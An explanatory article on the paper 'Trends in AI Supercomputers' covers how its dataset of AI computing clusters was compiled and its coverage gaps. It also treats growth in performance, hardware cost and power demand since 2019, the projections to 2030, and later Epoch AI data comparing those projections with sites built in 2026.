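# James Sanders and "Trends in AI Supercomputers": the growth, power demand and ownership of AI computing clusters

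## Who James Sanders is and how the AI supercomputer dataset was built

James Sanders is a data analyst who co-wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) with three others. The paper covers the large installations of specialised chips on which companies and governments train AI models. No comprehensive public dataset of these machines existed, so the team gathered information on about 500 of them from public sources such as press releases and news stories. They had to decide what to count and estimate how much they had missed. They then used the data to estimate how fast computing power, cost and electricity needs had grown since 2019, and to examine who owned the hardware.

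Sanders was a data analyst at Epoch AI in 2025, with a background in mathematics and economics, according to the short biographies under the paper's web summary (by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, the same four people who wrote the paper). He helped collect the data and co-wrote the guide to it, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). He was not listed on Epoch AI's team page in March 2026, so he probably no longer holds that title.

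Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. It keeps free public databases on AI models, the chips behind them and the data centers that house the chips. Sanders's co-authors included Konstantin Pilz, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim. Pilz, the lead author, was at Georgetown University and wrote for Epoch AI as a guest. Rahman managed Epoch AI's databases of models and hardware and later moved to AI governance work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Heim, a former Epoch AI researcher, studies how governments might use computing power to influence AI.

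### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor with dedicated circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), the main arithmetic in training and running AI models. NVIDIA makes most of them; its V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations of graphics processing unit (GPU). Google designs its own, called TPUs.

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The authors calculated each machine's speed by multiplying the maker's advertised maximum per chip by the number of chips. Real jobs run far below that maximum. When the authors estimate the size of machine a training run needed, they assume the machine reached 40% of its maximum.

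Speed also depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare lower precision to writing a sum of money as "$15 billion" instead of to the last cent, which is less exact but takes less memory. AI training mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8. Pilz and colleagues based their growth rates on 16-bit speed, which 92% of the machines in their analysis support. Using each machine's best speed in any format would have overstated the training speed of early systems that offered 8-bit arithmetic before developers widely trained with it.

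To make sizes easier to grasp, the paper often converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a machine's performance. The result depends on which speeds are compared. Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 37,632 AMD chips, comes to 14,566 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speeds, which the paper uses in its projections to 2030. Elsewhere the paper divides a machine's best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives 7,283 for Frontier. The second figure is half the first because the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while Frontier's AMD chips are no faster. Epoch AI says in its field definitions that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and that it works fairly well only for machines from about 2021 on.

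### Why the Top500 could not supply the answer

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, has appeared since 1993, and earlier studies of supercomputer trends relied on it alone. Owners enter it voluntarily. Cloud companies, which have many of the largest AI machines, have little reason to enter because the test ties up hardware and engineers that could be earning money. A promotional blog post brings them the same publicity and reveals less to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions.

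The Top500's test, LINPACK, is also a poor measure of AI capacity because it times machines solving systems of linear equations in 64-bit numbers, a far higher precision than AI training needs. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar LINPACK results, 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit precision.

Firms such as SemiAnalysis keep databases of AI machines, but they sell them to subscribers, rarely disclose their methods and focus more on current systems than on past ones.

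### What counted as one machine

Pilz and colleagues set two conditions for inclusion. The machine had to contain AI chips, which they checked against an existing Epoch AI hardware dataset or, failing that, against a list of features such as matrix units and high-bandwidth memory. When it started up, it also had to have at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer then running. A fixed threshold would have worked poorly over six years of such growth, since a leading machine of 2019 would be very small by 2025 standards. The relative threshold was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025.

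Some cases still required judgement. The processors in China's Sunway OceanLight serve mainly as ordinary central processors, and the authors were unsure whether to call them AI chips. They included the system because its processors handle 16-bit arithmetic and it ranked among the ten most powerful of its day.

The harder problem was deciding where one supercomputer ends and the next begins. Counting the chips in a single building would split up systems that span neighbouring halls on a fast network. A fixed radius of two or five miles would require exact locations, which the authors mostly lacked. In principle, the best test is whether the chips can train a large model together, at any distance. This is plausible, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained models across several sites, but owners almost never publish the network details needed to apply the test. The authors therefore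 counted each contiguous campus as one supercomputer, and accepted that their data would not show when a developer had joined several campuses for one training run.

They also counted machines whose networking might be too weak for large training runs, because an owner can replace the network for roughly 10–20% of the cost of the whole system. The dataset therefore records the machines' potential performance, which can differ from their practical usefulness. AMD's MI300X chip, for instance, has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but analysts at SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software.

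### From 20,000 web pages to 57 machines

The search covered January 2019 to March 2025 in close to 190 consecutive 12-day windows. For each window, a program searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "A100 cluster" and kept the top 10 to 30 results per phrase. The short windows presumably keep the most famous machines from dominating the results. The authors also ran searches for each country and each year, and give "Albania AI supercomputer" as an example.

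This produced more than 20,000 web pages. The authors used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract any clusters mentioned on each page, with the number and type of chips. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand, looking up chips, start date, owner and location. An Epoch AI staff member rechecked more than 500 important entries, focusing on very large systems, outliers and most of the Chinese systems.

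The Top500 helped fill gaps for machines that took part in it. It usually lists the number of accelerator cores, and dividing that by the number of cores per chip gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's own list of notable AI models helped identify machines that had trained them. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

The result was 825 entries, many of them doubtful or not yet built. The authors then cut them down in stages.

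| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| None (everything collected) | – | 825 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not running by March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

The shares by country and by type of owner are based on the 470 remaining machines. Of these, 389 started up in 2019 or later, fewer than the "500 AI supercomputers" in the paper's abstract. The growth rates are based on only the 57 machines that were among the world's ten most powerful at 16-bit precision when they first ran. Their start dates are approximate. Owners rarely announce the day a machine starts work, so the authors generally used the date of the first report of its existence, which they expect to be a few weeks or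 months late.

### What the dataset misses

The authors estimate, based on several comparisons, that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. It includes about 1.2 million chips, or roughly 9–12% of the estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million produced. It covers about 15% of the reported holdings of eight large companies. In China, it covered between 10 and 20% of the national total published by the market-research firm IDC from 2020 to 2024. The authors also found a plausible machine for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, but official confirmation for only a third.

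The dataset's coverage is very uneven. It includes 43% of Meta's estimated H100s and none of Apple's. It has between 20 and 37% of all the H100-class chips NVIDIA had made by the end of 2024, but under 4% of Google's TPUs. Much of this difference comes from publicity, since NVIDIA and AMD sell to outside customers and like to advertise successful projects, while Google gains little by describing more than a few of its own. For Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the paper lists coverage as 10% in one summary and 0% in the detailed comparison. The totals used to calculate these percentages are also uncertain, with estimates of H100 production alone ranging from 2.5 to 4.5 million.

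Because of these gaps, the authors limited their conclusions. They reported the split between public and private owners because the shift toward companies was large throughout the data and fuller data would probably strengthen it, since companies disclose less than governments do. They reported the split between countries because they could check it against outside figures, although this check was limited because IDC's total covers China and they found no reliable equivalent for anywhere else. They did not compare individual companies or chip types, because gaps in the data could easily have produced the result. They warn that one newly discovered machine can noticeably change the overall distribution.

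The growth rates depend only on the top of the ranking, so missing small machines affect them less than secrecy about the largest ones does. If a company never mentions its largest site, lower-ranked machines move up and the omission can't be seen in the data.

### Why the Chinese entries have no names

The public version of the dataset hides the names of Chinese systems, removes links to sources and rounds every figure to one significant digit, so a machine with 14,000 chips would be listed as having 10,000. Epoch AI says this protects its sources. Attention from American think tanks had reportedly made Chinese institutions less open, and owners who recognised their machine in the data might delete the page that described it. According to the paper, Chinese web pages cited in public reports have disappeared or turned into malware. The authors also withhold their search method for China,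 though researchers can ask for access.

The precaution is reasonable, but it makes the work harder to check. Only 59% of the 482 records in the processed public dataset include an owner's name or a link to a source, and the Chinese entries probably account for most of the rest. Outsiders are therefore largely unable to verify the Chinese half of any US–China comparison.

### Reception, a new name and a successor

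A version of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* appeared at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract emphasizes ownership more than the original does and suggests that the public sector's shrinking share may cut academic researchers off from frontier capabilities. The website Human Progress reprinted the main findings. A public tracker of data centers and their government approvals makes more substantial use of the work. According to Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the tracker uses Epoch AI's cluster data and its later data-center database as a baseline.

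The dataset was still called *AI Supercomputers* in an update of 23 July 2025 (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). By 6 September it had been renamed *GPU Clusters*, because many of the entries are groups of chips that do other work or lack the network for the most demanding AI jobs. Epoch AI last updated the dataset in March 2026. It now labels it "deprecated" and sends readers to a different database.

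That successor began on 4 November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented 13 large American sites with about 15% of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the hub covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements* lists Ben Cottier, Yafah Edelman and Rohan Parekh first among the contributors and does not include Sanders.

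Sanders and his co-authors usually started from a published number of chips and calculated the electricity they would need. For the newer database, analysts start from the building, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. They find a site on satellite images, count its cooling units and the fans on them, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat, so this estimate also gives the power available to the computers. Dividing that by the power each chip and its server need gives the number of chips. The analysts check their results against company statements and permits for backup generators. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

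Coverage has risen mainly because owners can't easily hide a site's cooling towers, even if they don't announce the site. But standard AWS buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, sites under 100 megawatts often go unnoticed, and the type of chip is often inferred from what the owner had recently bought. Epoch AI believes that four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

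The new database also defines a data center more loosely. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. With few exceptions, the database includes only sites that started operating in 2024 or later. The older dataset remains Epoch AI's record of how the largest machines grew in earlier years.

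## How fast performance and hardware cost have grown

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to the performance and start dates of the 57 machines that ranked in the top ten. They did the same for the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the cost of the hardware. The table also shows the record holders at the start and end of the period, which were Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge, and Colossus, a site in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

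| | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Colossus ÷ Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 9 months | 3.46 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^20 | 57 |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6× (1.5–1.8) | 18 months | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 |
| Performance per chip (16-bit FLOP/s) | 1.6× (1.5–1.7) | 18 months | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 8 |
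| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× (1.8–2.1) | 13 months | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 |

Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, so it doubled about every nine months. (Anything that grows by a factor g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm.) A machine's performance is the number of chips times the performance of each chip. Both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and 1.6 × 1.6 is 2.56, close to the measured 2.5.

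The 16-bit performance of AI chips in general grew by only 1.38× a year. Performance per chip grew faster in the leading AI supercomputers, probably because their owners bought the newest models. Traditional supercomputers also grew more slowly than the leading AI machines. The 64-bit performance of the top machine in the Top500 grew by 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to chips designed for AI arithmetic and to company budgets, which rose faster than government budgets.

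Hardware cost grew more slowly than performance, so each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Cost also grew faster than the number of chips, so hardware spending per chip rose by almost a fifth annually.

### Summit was well above the trend

Colossus was 57 times as powerful as Summit, which works out to growth of only 1.9× a year over a little more than six years. Growth of 2.5× a year would have made it almost 300 times as powerful.

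The two rates differ because Summit started up in 2018 and isn't one of the 57 machines. The authors found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that lay well above the later trend, but they couldn't tell whether these were the largest machines until 2021 or whether the dataset was missing others. They left these systems out because they had too little data from before 2019, and they say including them would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. The 2.5× rate therefore describes the machines that entered the top ten from 2019 on, and the record rose more slowly.

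A footnote in the paper gives Summit's performance as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. Summit's 27,648 chips each perform about 125 trillion operations a second, for a total of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The footnote's figure would also make Colossus less than six times as powerful as Summit, rather than the more than 50 times given in the main text.

### How the authors estimated cost

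Hardware cost here means the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, without the building or electricity. The authors used the owner's published figure if there was one. Otherwise they calculated:

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 adds the cost of the rest of the server and comes from comparing the prices of complete NVIDIA servers with those of single chips. The factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, which "Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates at 19% of the final cost. The factor of 0.85 takes off 15% because large buyers usually negotiate a discount.

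Colossus's $7 billion cost is $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips. Dividing that by 1.71, the product of the three factors, gives an implied price of about $20,000 for the chip alone, before the discount.

The authors expect the true cost of a machine to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that range is about $2.3 billion to $21 billion. Chipmakers rarely publish wholesale prices, so the authors relied on retailers and expert reports. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they inferred a price from similar NVIDIA chips. Discounts also vary widely. Microsoft reportedly got 33% off, and Oak Ridge close to 50% off the chips in Summit. Published costs are an imperfect check on the estimates because they come mostly from public projects and some include years of operating expenses.

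An error that affects every machine equally would not change the growth rate. But if, for instance, the largest buyers got bigger discounts in later years, applying a single 15% discount throughout would make costs seem to rise faster than they did. The 1.8–2.1× interval presumably reflects only the scatter of the machines around the trend line.

### Larger machines and longer training runs

The total computation used to train the largest AI models grew by 4.2× a year between 2018 and 2024 (90% interval 3.6–4.9). It grew faster than the machines' performance, partly because the largest training runs also became about 1.4 times as long each year. Total computation is speed multiplied by time, so their growth rates multiply.

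But 2.5 × 1.4 is only 3.5. The figures match when counting only company-owned machines, which trained most of the large models, and using each machine's best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. By that measure, the performance of the leading machines grew 3.0× a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 is 4.2.

Pilz and colleagues also calculated how powerful a machine each of the largest training runs needed. The required performance grew 3.4× a year, which is not significantly different from 3.0×. Throughout the period, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance these runs required, not counting the experiments developers run beforehand.

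Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because by 2030 they would last 16 months, longer than the optimal length estimated in an earlier analysis. If they stop lengthening, AI supercomputers will have to grow faster to keep training compute rising by 4–5× a year.

### The projection to 2030

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" projects growth to 2030 by applying the yearly growth rates to Colossus. Over five years, performance is multiplied by 98, the number of chips by 10.5 and cost by 25. In June 2030 the leading machine would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s with two million chips, each about ten times as fast as an H100. The hardware would cost $173 billion, which the paper rounds to $200 billion, and the building about $90 billion more. The paper describes the method as simplistic and the results as rough.

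"Trends in AI Supercomputers" predicted that there would be enough chips. NVIDIA made between 2 and 4.5 million H100s a year, and an earlier study expected AI chip production to grow by 1.3× to 2× annually. That gives 7.4 to 144 million chips in 2030, of which the leading machine would need between 1 and 27%. The paper also predicted that there would be enough money, as long as AI earned enough to justify the spending. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon's AWS more than $100 billion, while OpenAI had announced up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project. The paper expected electricity to be the main obstacle.

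The projection depends heavily on its starting point. In June 2024 the leading cluster was one of Meta's, with 2.43 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 2.5× growth a year, that would reach about 5 × 10^19 by March 2025, a quarter of what Colossus had. Colossus was therefore about a year and a half ahead of the trend from Meta's cluster. Starting the projection from Meta's cluster would give 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2030 instead of 2 × 10^22.

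However, Meta's cluster is a low starting point, because the record had risen only 1.7-fold in the two years before. Frontier, which held the record in June 2022, had 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At the same growth rate from there, the record would have reached 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, close to Colossus's actual performance. Colossus may therefore have returned the record to its trend after a slow period.

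### The record since 2024

Data from 2026 suggests that the projection was too low, at least for its first years. In June 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown by 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record after Colossus. Meta's Prometheus held it at the end of May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's second Memphis site had reached 1.11 million by mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

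| Date of projection | Leading machine as projected in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Largest site, actual or planned (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 1.11 million (Colossus 2, June 2026) |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1.82 million (Colossus 2, planned for early 2027) |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion, planned for January 2028) |

Part of the gap in 2026 arises because the paper's June 2026 figure includes only 12 months of growth since March 2025 instead of 15. Including all 15 months gives about 630,000, which Colossus 2 still exceeded by three-quarters. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, above the paper's projection for June 2027.

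The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. The projection uses 16-bit speeds, while Epoch AI now uses 8-bit speeds because it understands that major labs train at that precision. The change makes little difference for Colossus 2, because its NVIDIA chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Epoch AI's newer database also groups nearby buildings even if no network connects them, so its largest site may not be the largest machine for training. The seven-month doubling time describes only the record holder, while the paper's nine months describes every machine that entered the top ten.

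The faster rate is also uncertain because it comes from only ten observations. When Cottier varied the data within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year, a range that includes the paper's 2.5×. Construction plans suggest growth will be slower for a while. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and thinks planned sites are more likely to be delayed than finished early. In June it expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but the late-November ranking lists it at 770,000.

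The projected cost was also too low. The paper projected a hardware cost of $14 billion for June 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by then, including the facility. The paper cites an industry estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for facilities, at which a facility for the site's 946 megawatts of computing equipment would cost about $11 billion. That leaves about $25 billion for hardware, nearly twice the projection, for a machine with more than twice the projected computing power.

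Chip supply has so far supported the view in "Trends in AI Supercomputers". According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs. At that pace, it would ship two million in less than eight months. But if total supply keeps growing by 2.5× a year, the largest site can grow by 3.3× a year only by taking a rising share of the world's chips.

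### Whether financing limits growth

Spending has far outgrown the amounts that "Trends in AI Supercomputers" cited in 2025. FactSet (2026) expected capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed $690 billion in the 2026 financial year. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. A $200 billion machine would cost a little over a quarter of the July figure.

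Spending is growing faster than the cash to pay for it. An Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder found that the five companies' capital spending grew by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that this had already begun to happen in the second quarter. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. The companies are still very profitable, but further growth increasingly depends on outside money. Alphabet, for example, has raised $85 billion by selling shares.

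Investors have lent even to much younger companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Campbell Hutcheson, looks at Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. About $15 billion pays for five data centers, with Google covering part of the losses if the rent goes unpaid. The other $34.5 billion pays for TPUs that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom guarantees much of this, but investors lent $4.5 billion without its guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute in the near term.

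The case is good evidence that a leading developer can borrow on this scale if its suppliers share the risk. It is less evidence of how lenders would behave in a slump, which could weaken Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time. The Information takes the opposite view and calls capital the main bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that may find it harder to borrow than Google or Amazon.

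AI revenue has grown quickly enough to encourage lenders. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May, but its spending on computing is also rising by about 4× a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

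Worldwide AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Another four years of 70% growth would take it above $8 trillion. A single $200 billion machine would take only a fifth of a $1 trillion annual budget, so building one wouldn't require nearly that much growth.

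## How much power the machines need and the 9-gigawatt projection for 2030

If the growth that Pilz and colleagues measured continues, the leading AI supercomputer will need about 9 gigawatts (GW) of electricity in June 2030. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. In early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a data center campus larger than 1 GW, so the researchers expected electricity supply to limit growth before chips or money did.

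### How the authors estimated power

Only 15% of the machines in the dataset have a power figure from their owner. The authors estimated the other 85% with a formula:

peak power = chip power rating × number of chips × 2.03 × power usage effectiveness

The chip power rating, or thermal design power, is the most power a chip should draw under sustained load, which is 700 watts for an H100. The factor of 2.03 accounts for the power drawn by the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. The authors took it from the specifications of an NVIDIA H100 server and applied it to every type of chip.

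Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power a whole facility draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. It accounts for cooling and for losses in power conversion, and a perfect facility would score 1. (The paper's main text states the ratio upside down, but the appendix has it the right way round.) For Colossus, the calculation is:

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 312 MW

The chips account for 140 MW, other computing equipment for 144 MW, and cooling and power conversion for 28 MW. The paper rounds the total to 300 MW, about as much as 250,000 American households use.

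Epoch AI's newer database leaves out the last step and ranks sites by IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. The paper's formula gives Colossus 284 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI now estimates 278 MW for February 2025. The two figures are close, but both probably rely on the company's description of its chips.

The allowance for cooling is less certain. Specialised AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the average for all American data centers. The authors subtracted the same 0.29 from the national average in every other year, which gave 1.22 for 2019 and 1.10 for 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses higher values, about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless there is specific evidence about a site. At a PUE of 1.4, Colossus would have needed about 400 MW.

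The authors checked their method on machines whose owners had published a figure, and found a correlation of 0.97 between reported and calculated power. This shows that the formula gets the machines' relative power about right, but every estimate could still be off by the same proportion, because the correlation would be just as high if they were all 30% too low. Some of the reported figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole facility. The Top500 lists average power during its test, so the authors multiplied those figures by 1.5 to approximate the peak and then by the PUE.

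### Peak power and energy used

The formula gives the power a site needs when every chip runs at full load. Utilities have to plan for that peak, but average consumption is lower. Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, a model that xAI trained on Colossus:

246 million H100-hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours

The calculation multiplies by 0.75 because chips typically draw about three-quarters of their peak power during training. At the household consumption the paper assumes, 310 gigawatt-hours would supply about 29,000 American homes for a year. If all 200,000 chips had worked only on this run, it would have lasted 51 days and drawn about 255 megawatts on average, compared with a peak of about 340 megawatts under the same assumptions.

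Epoch AI estimated that xAI's training run cost $490 million. At its assumed electricity prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power would account for $25 million to $62 million, or 5–13% of the total. The number of H100-hours is quite uncertain because xAI's public statements about the training were vague.

### Power demand doubled about once a year

The peak power of the leading machines grew 2.0× a year between 2019 and early 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.6–2.2×. Summit had the highest demand at the start of the period, at 13 MW. The paper also gives a doubling time of 13 months, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9× a year.

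Efficiency, measured as 16-bit performance per watt of facility power, improved by 1.34× a year, so the same performance took about 25% less electricity each year. Performance itself grew by 2.5× a year, so power demand grew by about 1.9× (2.5 ÷ 1.34), in line with the 13-month doubling time. The number of chips grew by only 1.6× a year, so power per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, rose by roughly a fifth annually.

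Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all of the efficiency gain to better chips. Efficiency jumped whenever a new generation such as the A100 or H100 arrived, while the fall in PUE from 1.22 to 1.10 added less than 2% a year. The method partly guarantees this result, because the formula uses the same value, 2.03, for every machine, so more efficient network switches or processors would not change the estimates. The overall rate of improvement is better supported, since the most efficient machines in the Top500 improved by a similar 1.31× a year between 2013 and 2023.

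### How sensitive the projection is

The 2030 figure depends heavily on the growth rate. The table shows the result of applying each rate to 300 MW for five and a quarter years, from March 2025 to June 2030.

| Growth in power per year | Power in June 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.6× (bottom of the 90% interval) | 3.5 GW |
| 1.9× (doubling every 13 months) | 9 GW |
| 2.0× (the paper's central estimate) | 11 GW |
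| 2.2× (top of the 90% interval) | 19 GW |

The paper's 9 GW projection matches the 13-month doubling time. It is also close to the 9.6 GW that 2.0× annual growth would give over five years, the period used for the paper's other projections. With two million chips, the projected machine would need 4.5 kilowatts per chip, almost three times as much as Colossus.

Other forecasts from the period fall within this range. The paper cites a 2024 extrapolation by Sevilla and colleagues that reached 6 GW. In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training run would need more than 4 GW by 2030.

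EPRI's figure is lower mainly because it is a minimum and covers a single training run, while the 9 GW figure is the peak demand of everything on one campus. A run may use only part of a site, since the largest machines have been far larger than the largest runs required. A run can also use several sites, so a 4 GW run wouldn't necessarily need a 4 GW campus.

### What companies have built since

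The paper projected that the leading machine would need 600 MW in June 2026. By the middle of that month, Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power. With cooling and power conversion, the total is just over 1 GW at the paper's PUE of 1.10, or 1.3 GW at Epoch AI's usual 1.4, which is about twice the projection. The site also had more than twice the projected computing power, so the difference is due to its size rather than poor efficiency.

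In the table below, the last column multiplies IT power by 1.4 for SpaceXAI's site and by 1.2 for Microsoft's.

| Date of projection | Projected facility power | Largest site by IT power | Estimated facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 600 MW | Colossus 2, 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
| June 2027 | 1 GW | Colossus 2, 1,531 MW (planned for February 2027) | 2.1 GW |
| June 2028 | 2 GW | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, 2,263 MW (planned for May 2028) | 2.7 GW |

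In September 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis by Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of the record for IT power at a single site. Since mid-2024 the record had grown by 2.3× a year (90% interval 1.9–2.7×), doubling every ten months. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power grew by 3.3× a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 implies that energy efficiency improved by about 1.4× a year, close to the 1.34× in "Trends in AI Supercomputers".

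Campos and Cottier had only six records, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own previous record. When they varied the dates and power figures within their likely errors, most growth rates fell between 1.5× and 2.9×. That range includes the paper's 2.0×, so the evidence that growth has sped up is weak.

The newer data also suggests that the paper missed some large sites before Colossus. The paper's leading machine in June 2024 is a Meta cluster that needed 40 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's Papillion site in Nebraska had 79 MW of IT power by January 2023 and 237 MW by August 2024. By the later date it held 80,000 H100-equivalents, compared with fewer than 25,000 in Meta's cluster. The jump to Colossus in early 2025 was therefore much smaller than it looks in the paper. Google discloses little about its machines, so this is the kind of omission the authors warned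 about.

Construction plans suggest that growth will slow after 2027. The sites that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 have about half the power that the ten-month doubling would predict. A trend fitted with a break between past and planned sites gives growth of 1.5× a year after the break. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it comes from five sites whose schedules may change.

These rates lead to quite different figures for 2030. If Fairwater Wisconsin reaches 2.7 GW on time in May 2028 and the record then grows by 1.5× a year, the record will be a little over 6 GW in June 2030. To reach 9 GW by then, it would have to grow by about 1.8× a year.

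No site in Epoch AI's ranking comes close to 9 GW. But the ranking includes a planned site only once construction has started, and Epoch AI found that large sites take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Construction of the largest supercomputer of 2030 may therefore not have started yet. The older dataset, which also includes announcements, lists a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, but it is unclear whether the campus would operate as one machine.

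### Whether electricity is the main constraint

Pilz and colleagues thought a 2 GW machine was likely to be feasible in 2028, but they had doubts about much larger ones. No existing industrial facility needed several gigawatts, and a 9 GW site would face long permitting processes, shortages of electrical equipment and probably local opposition. Sites of 1 or 2 GW therefore don't disprove their argument, even if companies build them ahead of schedule.

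Evidence about the electricity grid supports "Trends in AI Supercomputers". Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that data centers of more than 100 MW announced in 2025 would need twice as much power as those announced in 2024. It concluded that North American grids, already under heavy strain, could not support the increase. Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) describes an International Energy Agency report that found electricity production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centers.

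Many companies now plan their own power plants, usually gas-fired, instead of waiting for the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, almost 20 times what the projected 2030 machine would need. It also reports that about 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants are under construction on the grid, in large part because of data centers. Some of the planned capacity may never be built, so the 177 GW figure is a better measure of what companies intend than of how much power they will have.

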